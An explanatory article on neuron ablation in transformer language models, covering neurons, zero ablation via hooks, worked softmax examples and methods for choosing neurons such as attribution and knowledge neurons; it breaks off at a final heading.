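# Neuron ablation in language models: what setting a neuron to zero removes and what it leaves

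## What a neuron in a language model is, and how it can hold part of a fact

Neuron ablation is a way to find out what individual units inside a language model, called neurons, contribute to its output. A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting, one step at a time, what comes next. The experimenter holds the output of some neurons at zero or another fixed value while the model runs, and measures which predictions get worse. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They found 4,157 neurons (about 0.9% of the model's neurons) whose output rose with how story-like a text was, and ablated all of them at once. The model's prediction error then grew most on the most story-like texts. The correlation between the increase in error and how story-like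 a text was came to 0.65, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size.

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin *ablatus*, "carried away", and was used in surgery before it was used in computing. In the nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and inferred each part's function from what the animal could no longer do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not tell how much each one contributed to overall performance, and removing a component was a way to find out. A brain lesion is permanent, but an ablated neuron in a language model works as before once the experimenter ends the intervention.

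Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" in a broader sense that is closer to Newell's. In an ablation study, researchers leave out part of a system (a layer, a step of the training procedure, a source of data), often train the reduced system from scratch, and compare the scores. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) uses the word this way for the variants it trains of a 29-million-parameter model. A system trained without a part can learn to compensate for its absence. Neuron ablation happens after training, when the model can no longer adapt, so it measures what the finished model relies on.

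### From a text to a prediction

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most work on ablation follows the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum of the token's original vector and the layers' additions the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

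Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token separately (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026). Given the text "The capital of Ireland is", the model predicts the next word from the stream of the last token, "is". That word alone doesn't identify the country, so attention has to bring information over from "capital" and "Ireland" before a feed-forward block can use it at that position.

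After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's output vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. This score, called the token's logit, is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers. Adding 1 to the logit of "Dublin" while leaving the other logits unchanged therefore multiplies its odds against any other token by *e*, about 2.7.

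### The neuron

Inside the feed-forward block there is a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the residual stream, and each unit of this hidden layer is one neuron. A neuron does two things with the vector x that it receives from the stream (most models rescale x first):

a = f(r·x + b)

contribution = a·w

Here r is a vector of read weights, and its dot product with x measures how well the stream's current state matches the direction of r. The number b is a constant offset, which many models omit, and f is a simple non-linear function. In the original transformer, f was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result a is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when a is large. The block then multiplies a by a second vector, the write weights w, and adds the product to the residual stream. The block's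 output is the sum of these products over all its neurons, plus a constant in some models.

In a three-dimensional example, let r = (1, 1, −1), b = −1 and w = (0, 0.5, −1). For a token whose stream holds x = (2, 1, 0), the dot product of r and x is 3. Adding the offset b gives 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the neuron adds 2·w = (0, 1, −2) to the stream. For a token with x = (0, 0, 2), the dot product plus the offset is −3. ReLU turns this into 0, so the neuron adds nothing.

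The weights were the same in both cases, but the activations differed. Training sets r, b and w, which then stay fixed whatever text the model processes. The model computes a new activation for every token of every text and discards it afterwards, so a neuron has an activation only on a given token of a given text. Anything the model retains from training between one use and the next must therefore be in the weights. An experimenter who holds an activation at zero removes the neuron's contribution to the current computation but leaves r and w unchanged.

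Terms vary between papers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a neuron as a pair of "key weights" and "value weights", its names for the read weights and write weights. Oh and colleagues use the terms "reader" and "writer". In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025), the "key" is the activation itself, so "key" can mean either a fixed vector or a changing number, depending on the paper.

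### Gated neurons

Most current models use a slightly more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single reading step with two and multiplied the results:

a = f(g·x) × (r·x)

The vector g acts as a gate: when f(g·x) is close to zero, the neuron's activation is also close to zero, however well x matches r. A gated neuron has two vectors of read weights and one of write weights, so the block needs three weight matrices instead of the older design's two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per block by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. The gated versions still predicted missing stretches of text better than the ungated ones. SwiGLU reached a held-out error (log-perplexity, lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation, attributing the results to "divine benevolence". According to *The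 Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the reasons remain poorly understood, although SwiGLU has become standard in open models such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2.

For ablation, the main difference is that a gated activation can be positive or negative. A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector or add nothing, while a gated neuron adds the vector on some tokens and subtracts it on others, depending on the sign of r·x. The signs are partly a matter of convention. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that reversing both r and w leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel. A large negative activation can therefore matter as much as a large positive one.

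### Feed-forward blocks as key-value memories

One way to interpret the formula is that a neuron's read weights pick out a pattern in the input and its write weights supply something to add when the pattern occurs, much as a dictionary pairs an entry with its definition. The designers of the transformer noted this resemblance in 2017, as *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) records. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) turned it into a testable conjecture that each key (the read weights) captures a pattern in the preceding text, and the matching value (the write weights) represents the words likely to follow that pattern.

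They tested it on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For the first half of the conjecture, they drew ten random neurons from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then searched these passages for recurring patterns. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the passages. Neurons in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features. For example, one in the first layer fired on passages ending in "substitutes". Neurons in the higher layers responded to topics more often, and one in the last layer fired on text about television shows. Only one person annotated each neuron, and the 25 strongest examples reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly, so the evidence that these patterns exist is stronger than the evidence that they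 fully describe each neuron.

The evidence for the second half of the conjecture was weaker. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron's write weights as if they were the final state of the stream and read off the word they favoured most. They then checked whether this word followed the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%, but the large majority of neurons still had no match. In one striking case, a neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next word in 92% of its fifty strongest examples (such as "owing in large").

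Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's output. On a typical token, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. When the layer's top word matched that of one of its neurons, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of".

### What it means to store that Dublin is the capital of Ireland

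A model that continues "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" has learned an association between a cue and a completion. Its weights contain no sentence about Dublin. On the key-value reading, the association consists of neurons whose read weights match the state of the stream after this cue and whose write weights raise the logit of "Dublin". Ignoring a final rescaling of the stream, a neuron with activation a and write weights w adds a × (w·u) directly to that logit, where u is the output vector for "Dublin".

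A fact can be spread across several neurons. Suppose, as an invented example, that one neuron fires on Irish subjects and adds 2 to the logits of "Dublin", "Cork" and "Irish", while another fires on requests for a capital and adds 2 to "Dublin", "Paris" and "Madrid". Both fire on the prompt "The capital of Ireland is". "Dublin" gains 4 and each of the other words gains 2, so the right answer gets the largest increase even though neither neuron is specific to the capital of Ireland. Each neuron holds part of this fact and contributes to many others.

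The same overlap appears in a simpler kind of memory that *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses as a model of fact storage. It stores facts in a single matrix W by adding up one product for each fact:

W = v(Dublin) k(Ireland)ᵀ + v(Paris) k(France)ᵀ + …

Here k is a vector for the cue and v a vector for the answer. Multiplying W by k(Ireland) gives v(Dublin) times the squared length of k(Ireland), plus v(Paris) times the dot product of the two cue vectors, plus a similar term for each of the other facts. If the cue vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the unwanted terms are close to zero and the result is close to a multiple of v(Dublin). Every fact is stored across the same set of numbers, so no single entry in the matrix could be labeled "Dublin". The paper argues that a feed-forward block can be recast as a memory of this kind if its inputs are suitably transformed.

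How far trained models work this way is an open question. Geva and colleagues studied recurring phrases and topics, not facts about the world. Later experiments have cast doubt on extending their result to facts, but that extension still shaped much of the work on ablation, including the search for "knowledge neurons", which are neurons estimated to contribute strongly to one fact across several wordings of it.

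Newer evidence also complicates the idea that write weights stand for words. Oh and colleagues trained models of up to 405 million parameters and compared the read and write weights of every neuron. In the largest model, 83% of neurons had write weights pointing against their own read direction, compared with the half expected by chance. When such a neuron fires, it reduces the signal that made it fire. Elhage and colleagues had noticed neurons like this in 2021 and suggested that they clear old information out of the stream. Oh and colleagues also found that most neurons act through neurons in later layers, which read the changed stream, and that the few that move the logits directly are mostly in the last layers. They found that the model learns the pairing of read and write weights. When they attached write weights to the wrong neurons and resumed training, the write weights changed to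 fit their new read weights.

These models are small, and the proportions may differ in large ones. But if the finding carries over, a neuron could be essential to producing "Dublin" even though its write weights aren't particularly aligned with the word, because a later neuron can't fire without its contribution.

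## Setting a neuron to zero, step by step

A zero ablation compares two runs of one model on one text. The first run is normal, and in the second the experimenter holds the activations of the chosen neurons at zero. The experimenter:

1. runs the model on the text and keeps the scores it gives to the possible next words;
2. records the neurons' activations during this run, which show which neurons fired and how strongly;
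3. runs the model on the same text again, replacing the chosen activations with zero as soon as the layer has computed them;
4. lets the later layers compute as usual from the changed residual stream;
5. compares the two sets of scores.

Liu and colleagues write the replacement as a mask, a list with a 0 for each chosen neuron and a 1 for every other neuron in the layer. Each activation gets multiplied by its entry in the mask m before it meets the write weights:

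output = m₁a₁w₁ + m₂a₂w₂ + m₃a₃w₃ + …

An entry of 1 leaves a neuron's contribution as it was, and an entry of 0 removes it.

The model recomputes the later layers with the neuron set to zero, so the comparison includes indirect effects. At a given token, every later layer receives a residual stream that lacks the neuron's contribution, and attention carries the difference to later tokens.

### Hooks

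An experimenter can set a neuron to zero without rewriting the model. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lets users attach a hook to any part of a model, which is a function that intercepts the numbers going into or coming out of that part. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) explains that a "forward pre-hook" runs before the part and can change its input, and a "forward hook" runs after it and can change its output. The rest of the computation uses whatever value the hook returns.

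A convenient place to intercept neurons is between the hidden layer and the matrix that holds the write weights. Each number passing through there is one neuron's activation. In a gated model the two readings have already been multiplied together by then, which is why Liu and colleagues ablated Llama's neurons at this point. In pseudocode close to PyTorch's own notation:

```
chosen = [0]                           # which neurons to ablate

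def zero_chosen(module, inputs):
    activations = inputs[0].clone()    # one number per token and neuron
    activations[..., chosen] = 0
    return activations

normal   = model(text)
handle   = write_matrix.register_forward_pre_hook(zero_chosen)
ablated  = model(text)
handle.remove()
restored = model(text)                 # same scores as "normal"
```

Researchers often use a library that wraps these commands. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes one function that runs a model and records its activations, and another that attaches hooks for a single run and then removes them. Hooks that a user attaches by hand stay in place until the user removes them, and according to the documentation, they will affect later runs. If the user forgets to remove an ablation hook, the next "normal" run is also ablated, and comparing the two runs can show no effect even when the ablation has one.

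### An example with three neurons

Suppose that a model has only three words to choose from, Dublin, London and Paris, and that three neurons write directly to their logits. On the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", the neurons have activations 2, 1 and 0. Their write weights, in the order Dublin, London, Paris, are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 3). The contributions are then:

2 × (1, 0, 0) = (2, 0, 0)

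1 × (0.5, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 1, 0.5)

0 × (0, 0, 3) = (0, 0, 0)

They add up to logits of (2.5, 1, 0.5). Softmax turns these into probabilities of 74% for Dublin, 16% for London and 10% for Paris. The table gives the result of zeroing different neurons.

| Neurons held at zero | Logits | Dublin | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 1, 0.5) | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| First | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 27% | 45% | 27% |
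| Second | (2, 0, 0) | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Third | (2.5, 1, 0.5) | 74% | 16% | 10% |
| First and second | (0, 0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Zeroing the first neuron lowers Dublin's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged, so London now has the highest logit. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100%, so when one word loses probability, the others gain it. An ablated model will therefore usually give a wrong answer rather than no answer.

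Setting the second neuron to zero raises Dublin's probability, even though the neuron adds 0.5 to Dublin's logit. This happens because the neuron adds twice as much to London's logit, so removing its contribution lowers London's logit more than Dublin's.

The third neuron has the largest write weights of the three, but zeroing it changes nothing because its activation on this prompt is already zero. On "The capital of France is" the activations might instead be 0, 1 and 1. The logits would then be (0.5, 1, 3.5), and zeroing the third neuron would cut the probability of Paris from 88% to 27%. An ablation therefore measures a neuron's effect only on the prompts tested, and a neuron that has no effect on those may be essential on others.

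Real neurons usually affect later neurons as well as the logits. Suppose that a fourth neuron, in a later layer, reads Dublin's running total, fires by the amount that this total exceeds 1.5, and adds its activation to Dublin's logit. In the normal run the total is 2.5, so the fourth neuron adds 1 and Dublin ends at 3.5. With the first neuron set to zero, the total is 0.5, the fourth neuron doesn't fire, and Dublin stays at 0.5. Dublin's logit has fallen by 3, although the first neuron directly added only 2. A later neuron with negative write weights could instead make the loss smaller. Since most of the neurons that Oh and colleagues examined act through later neurons, multiplying a neuron's activation by its write weights gives only a rough idea of what an ablation will do.

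### Comparing the outputs

The size of an effect depends on how it is measured. In the example, Dublin's logit was 1.5 above London's before the ablation and 0.5 below it afterwards, a change of 2, which is exactly what the first neuron contributed. The change in probability also depends on the other logits. If Dublin's logit had been 10 instead of 2.5, losing the same 2 would have lowered its probability only from 99.98% to 99.85%. So removing a neuron that contributes a lot to an answer may not change the model's top choice.

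Researchers often use perplexity for longer texts. For a single word, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and for a text it is the geometric mean of these values. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In the example, ablation raises the perplexity for "Dublin" from 1.36 to 3.65. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) ablated the chosen neurons in all layers at once and computed the perplexity of each of 100 examples with and without the ablation. It used both the ratio and the difference between the two perplexities to test whether these neurons mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

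Two ablations can produce similar test scores but very different perplexities. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, ablated whole layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that mixes two kinds of attention layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options, the intact model scored 49%. It scored 25% without its 18 "linear" attention layers and 21% without its 6 standard ones. Both scores are near the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly measure any further damage. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the linear layers and to 625 without the standard ones.

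An ablation can have a specific effect on one measure but not on another. After ablating the 4,157 story neurons in Llama, Liu and colleagues had the model write texts, which two other language models rated on five-point scales. The score for how clearly events followed one another dropped by 0.78 points, compared with 0.09 when random neurons were ablated. But when Llama had to choose the right ending for a short English story, ablating the story neurons did no more harm than ablating the same number of random ones. The neurons affect how Llama writes stories, but this test gives no evidence that Llama needs them to recognize a sensible ending.

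### What happens to the weights

Papers sometimes describe an ablated neuron as "nullified" or "removed". What becomes zero is its contribution. With the first neuron's activation at 0, the block computes

0 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0)

and adds this zero vector to the stream. The write weights on the left are still (1, 0, 0), and the neuron's read weights haven't changed either. When the experimenter lifts the mask, the model again computes 2 × (1, 0, 0) = (2, 0, 0), the logits return to (2.5, 1, 0.5), and Dublin is back at exactly 74%.

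This holds for a model of any size. Its scores depend only on the text, the weights and any intervention during the run, so with the same text and weights and no intervention, the scores return to their original values, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. PyTorch's documentation demonstrates this with a small network whose output changes when hooks are attached and matches the original once they are removed. The run has to start again from the beginning of the text. Models generating text usually store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, and results stored during an ablation would still lack the neuron's contribution.

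Researchers rely on this reversibility. Borobia and colleagues tested 84 conditions on another small model, Falcon-H1-0.5B, removing different components each time. Their hooks left the weights intact, so they could use the same copy of the model for every condition without reloading or retraining it.

The same property limits what an ablation can remove. When someone saves a PyTorch model in the usual way, the file contains its weights and some other numbers, but no activations or hooks. Anyone who loads the file gets the original model, including everything its weights stored about Dublin.

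### Zeroing the weights instead

An experimenter can get the same outputs by changing the weights. Write the output of a feed-forward block as

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The first term, a₁ × w₁, becomes the zero vector whether we set a₁ to zero or set every number in w₁ to zero. The other terms are the same in both cases, because a neuron's activation isn't an input to other neurons in its layer. The later layers therefore receive the same stream and compute the same scores for any text. If the chosen neurons are in several layers, the argument applies to each layer in turn, starting with the lowest.

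Setting the read weights and the offset to zero also works if the activation function gives 0 at 0, because the neuron then computes f(0·x + 0) = f(0) on every token. The usual functions all give 0 at 0. ReLU leaves 0 unchanged, while GELU and SiLU, two smoother functions common in newer models, multiply their input by another number. The older sigmoid function gives 0.5 at 0, so the neuron would add half its write vector to every token. The method also fails if the experimenter leaves the offset unchanged. For example, a ReLU neuron with read weights of zero and an offset of 1 has an activation of 1 on every token. In a gated neuron without offsets, zeroing either of the two vectors of read weights is enough, because either one makes the product zero.

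Researchers have used both routes, sometimes in the same paper. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. To measure how much neurons contributed to the model's recall of a fact, they set the neurons' activations to zero. To erase a type of fact, such as people's places of birth, they set the write weights of 20 neurons to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, removed neurons to take away a model's ability to write code. They described this as setting the activations to zero, and implemented it by zeroing the read weights, the offset and the write weights together. Zeroing the write weights alone would have given the same outputs.

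Masking a neuron is equivalent to zeroing its weights only if the mask covers every token, because a zeroed weight acts at every token. Liu and colleagues left the first position untouched, so zeroing the weights wouldn't have reproduced their experiment exactly. The experimenter also has to zero a complete set of weights. If only the middle entry of (0.5, 1, 0.5) becomes zero, the neuron stops supporting London but still supports Dublin and Paris. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), "zero-ablation" means setting damaged weights to zero, whether or not they make up whole neurons.

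The two models produce identical outputs but contain different information. The masked model still has the write weights (1, 0, 0). In the edited model they are (0, 0, 0), and the old values can't be recovered from those zeros, so restoring them takes a backup copy or further training. When an experimenter zeroes only the write weights, as Dai and colleagues did, the read weights stay unchanged. The neuron still fires on the same prompts, but its activation now multiplies a vector of zeros.

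### When zeroing raises an activation

Calling zero "off" makes sense for a ReLU neuron, whose activation can't go any lower. But for negative inputs, GELU falls to a minimum of about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28, and both return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. BERT uses GELU, and Dai and colleagues found that the neurons they had linked to facts had an average activation of −0.018 on randomly chosen prompts. Setting those neurons to zero would therefore slightly raise their average activation on such prompts.

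Even a small change of this kind can noticeably affect the output if the write weights are large. If the third neuron in the example had an activation of −0.17 instead of 0, it would subtract 0.51 from Paris's logit, leaving Dublin with 77% and Paris with 6%. Zeroing the neuron would return Dublin to 74% and Paris to 10%, so Paris's probability would rise even though the neuron's write weights favor Paris.

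In gated models, the negative values don't have to be small. If SiLU gives −0.2 and the neuron's second reading is 10, the neuron multiplies them to give an activation of −2. Activations can also be replaced with values other than zero, such as their average. In most of the models tested in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), using the average had nearly the same effects as using zero, because the average was close to zero.

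Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested directly whether the values below zero matter. In three gated models, they set SiLU's input to zero whenever it was negative. Since SiLU gives 0 at 0, this amounts to a zero ablation that applies only on tokens where the gate's input is negative. They did this to the small share of neurons in each layer whose gate inputs were distributed least like a bell curve. Treating 2% of the neurons this way doubled the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

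Treating 1% made all three models much worse at telling a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one, while treating random neurons had far less effect. In Llama, the extra errors fell mostly on words such as "the", on auxiliary verbs and on punctuation, and much less on nouns and main verbs. In neurons of this kind, a slightly negative gate is part of how the model processes grammar, so zeroing these neurons removes the negative gate's contribution as well as their positive activations.

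## Choosing which neurons to set to zero

BERT-base, the model in which Dai and colleagues looked for facts, has 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small modern model, has 239,616, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). To narrow down which neurons support the answer "Dublin", researchers usually give every neuron a score and ablate the ones with the highest scores. Depending on the scoring method, this scoring takes anywhere from one run of the model to a separate run for each neuron.

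### Neurons that fire most

The score that takes the least compute is the neuron's activation. A single run on the prompt produces an activation for every neuron, and the experimenter picks the neurons with the largest ones. In gated models, where activations can be strongly negative, it makes sense to rank neurons by the absolute value of their activations.

This finds the neurons whose read weights match the input. But it ignores the write weights, which determine what a neuron does to the output. To see why this matters, take the three-word model from the previous section and add another neuron to the original three. On "The capital of Ireland is" it has an activation of 5, and its write weights are (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). It contributes

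5 × (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) = (1.5, 1.5, 1.5)

so the logits rise from (2.5, 1, 0.5) to (4, 2.5, 2). The probabilities stay at 74% for Dublin, 16% for London and 10% for Paris. Adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by *e* to the power of c, and this factor cancels:

e^(z₁+c) / (e^(z₁+c) + e^(z₂+c) + e^(z₃+c)) = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

The new neuron fires more than twice as strongly as any other, yet zeroing it changes no probability, because it raises all words alike. Taking the size of the write weights into account doesn't solve the problem. The neuron's contribution is a vector of length 2.6, compared with 2 for the first neuron, which is the one that makes Dublin the top answer. (In a real model, a neuron like this could still matter if later neurons read what it writes.)

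Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested how well activation works as a score for choosing neurons. They collected questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months, and kept those where the model ranked the right answer among its top ten words. For each question, they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the largest activations. The average probability of the right answer rose from 7.1% to 8.6% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 22.9% in Llama-7B. Ranking neurons by activation multiplied by the length of the write vector gave almost the same result. They suggest that many strongly active neurons support competing words, as the second neuron in the example did for London.

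### Differences between two sets of texts

An experimenter can filter out neurons that have high activation scores on every prompt by running the model on two sets of texts, one with the property of interest and one without it, and subtracting each neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first. This takes more runs but still needs no gradients.

In the example, the four neurons have activations of 2, 1, 0 and 5 on the Irish prompt. On "The capital of France is", the first three have activations of 0, 1 and 1, and we can assume that the new neuron again has 5. The differences are 2, 0, −1 and 0. The first neuron now has the highest score, and the new neuron, which fired most, has a score of zero.

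Liu and colleagues used a graded version of the same idea to find the story neurons in Llama. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) compared choosing neurons by subtraction with choosing them by a plain average, using an "impact score" for each neuron instead of its activation. The two sets of inputs were 10,000 examples from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, and 10,000 random inputs. Deactivating the 28 neurons whose scores differed most between the sets, about 0.006% of the model's neurons, reduced performance by 17.8%. Deactivating the 28 with the highest average scores, or 28 random ones, had a negligible effect.

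Which neurons are selected depends on which texts are compared. A neuron that fires on every request for a capital fires equally on the Irish and French prompts, so this comparison misses it, although the model may rely on it for both answers. A comparison with texts that don't ask for a capital would find this neuron, but it would also find neurons that respond to the wording of the question. If one set of texts is longer or more formal than the other, some of the neurons with the largest differences will be responding to length or style. A large difference shows only that a neuron fires more on one kind of text, and its write weights may have nothing to do with the answer.

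### Contribution to the answer

An experimenter can combine the recorded activations with the model's write weights, which are available without any extra runs. Yu and Ananiadou's own score is the increase in the log probability of the right answer when one neuron's contribution is added to the residual stream. They take the stream just before the feed-forward block adds its output and compute the probability as if that stream were the final one, then do the same with the neuron's contribution added.

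In the example, if the three words start with equal logits, each has a probability of one third. Adding the first neuron's contribution alone raises Dublin's probability to 79%, which gives a score of 0.86. Adding the second neuron's contribution alone lowers it to 27%, which gives a score of −0.20. The third and fourth neurons both score zero, the third because it doesn't fire and the fourth because it raises all three logits equally.

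Zeroing the ten neurons with the highest scores cut the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large. This was the largest drop produced by any of the eight scores that Yu and Ananiadou tried. All eight use a single run per prompt, so the experiment doesn't compare this score with gradients.

This kind of score misses neurons that affect the answer only by making later neurons fire. Yu and Ananiadou call neurons that contribute directly to the answer "value neurons" and those that help to activate them "query neurons". To find query neurons, they took the dot product of what an earlier feed-forward neuron writes and what a value neuron in a later attention layer reads. Zeroing the top 1,000 query neurons for each question lowered the probability of the right answer by 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random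 neurons. Most of the query neurons in the shallow and middle layers weren't among the top 1,000 value neurons. The words favored by their write weights seldom had a recognizable connection to the answer, so a person reading those words would probably have missed these neurons too.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neuron's gradient measures how fast the model's output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, which works from the output back through the layers, computes the gradients for all neurons. Since the calculation follows every path from a neuron to the output, it includes effects that run through later neurons. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by its activation estimates how much the output would change if the activation were set to zero.

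For the first neuron in the example, the gradient of Dublin's probability is 0.74 × (1 − 0.74), or about 0.19. Multiplying this by the activation of 2 gives an estimated drop of 39 percentage points. The actual drop is 46 points, from 74% to 27% (both rounded). The fourth neuron has a gradient of zero, so its estimated drop is also zero, which is correct.

The estimate can be far off when the model is already confident. If the first neuron had an activation of 10 instead of 2, Dublin's probability would be above 99.9%, and a small change in the activation would hardly affect it. Activation times gradient would predict that setting the neuron to zero lowers the probability by about 0.1 percentage points, but the actual drop would be about 73 points.

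Integrated gradients avoid this by measuring the gradient at many values between zero and the actual activation. Dai and colleagues used this method to look for facts in BERT. Write P(a) for the probability of the correct answer when a neuron has activation a, P′(a) for the gradient of that probability, and ā for the neuron's activation in the normal run. The attribution score is

score = ā × ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

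which they approximated in 20 steps:

score ≈ (ā / 20) × [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

With one step, the formula is activation times gradient and gives 39 points for the first neuron. Two steps give 44 points, and twenty give 46, the same as the real effect. If only one neuron changes, the exact integral equals P(ā) − P(0), which is the drop that a zero ablation would cause.

Calculating the score separately for each neuron would therefore take more work than ablating each neuron. Changing many neurons together saves work because each backward pass gives all their gradients. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts. Varying one neuron at a time would have required about 6.6 million gradient calculations in that time, so they must have varied many at once. The resulting score measures a neuron's effect while other neurons are also below their normal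 activations, so it can differ from the effect of zeroing that neuron alone.

### The knowledge neurons of Dai and colleagues

Dai and colleagues made this method the standard way to look for the neurons behind a fact. They worked with 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, such as capitals and places of birth, and had an average of between eight and nine wordings for each kind. For each fact, they:

1. wrote prompts in several wordings and left the answer blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is __";
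2. computed the attribution score of all 36,864 neurons at the blank for each wording;
3. kept the neurons that scored above 0.2 times the highest score for that wording;
4. kept only those that passed this threshold in a large enough share of the wordings.

The last step was meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained. Dai and colleagues had started with a required share of 70% and adjusted it for each kind of fact until the average was between two and five. The number therefore partly reflects their procedure and doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

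Zeroing the neurons picked by attribution lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average. This is a relative change, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. Putting neurons through the same filters with activation as the score left 3.96 neurons per fact for comparison. Zeroing those reduced the probability by 1.47%. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17% for the neurons picked by attribution and lowered it by 1.27% for those picked by activation.

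The neurons picked by activation resembled the fourth neuron in the example. Their average activation was 2.47 on texts that contained both the subject and the answer of the fact, and 2.24 on randomly chosen texts. The neurons picked by attribution averaged 0.49 on texts with the subject and answer, and almost zero on the random texts. Two facts of different kinds shared an average of 1.92 neurons when the neurons were picked by activation, but only 0.09 when they were picked by attribution.

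For the capital of Ireland, the procedure picked two neurons. Their average activation was 6.36 on a passage about a trip to "Dublin, the capital and largest city of Ireland", with "Dublin" blanked out. The average was −0.30 on another passage that mentioned both Dublin and Ireland but didn't say that Dublin is the capital. These neurons seem to respond to the relation between the two places as well as to the names, although this evidence comes from the most and least activating passages for a single fact.

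Integrated gradients also find influential neurons in larger, gated models. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) used questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice. Zeroing the neurons for both facts made 77% of Mistral-7B's correct answers wrong, compared with 9% for random neurons. The figures were 92% and 4% in LLaMA3-8B. The difference was smaller in LLaMA2-7B, at 64% and 26%.

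A neuron can have a high attribution score for a fact without being specific to it. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the attribution method to Llama-2-7B and had the model answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Some neurons had high scores on many of the questions and supported the option letters "A" and "B" or common words such as "and" and "the". Keeping only the neurons that score highly across different wordings of a question doesn't remove them, because the model uses these neurons for every wording.

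Chen, Dejl and Toni therefore gave less weight to neurons that appeared for many questions and excluded the most common ones. They then divided the effect of zeroing the chosen neurons on the intended questions by the effect on unrelated ones. For questions from six school subjects, the ratio was 1.0 with the adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, so zeroing affected unrelated questions just as much. The ratio was also 1.0 for neurons picked by activation, and 5.6 with the corrections. For questions in six languages, the corrections raised it from 1.8 to 36. This shows that attribution benefits from a contrast between prompts, much as activation does. It doesn't show that the neurons controlled the answers, because a ratio can be large when the effect on unrelated questions is tiny.

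### Zeroing neurons one at a time

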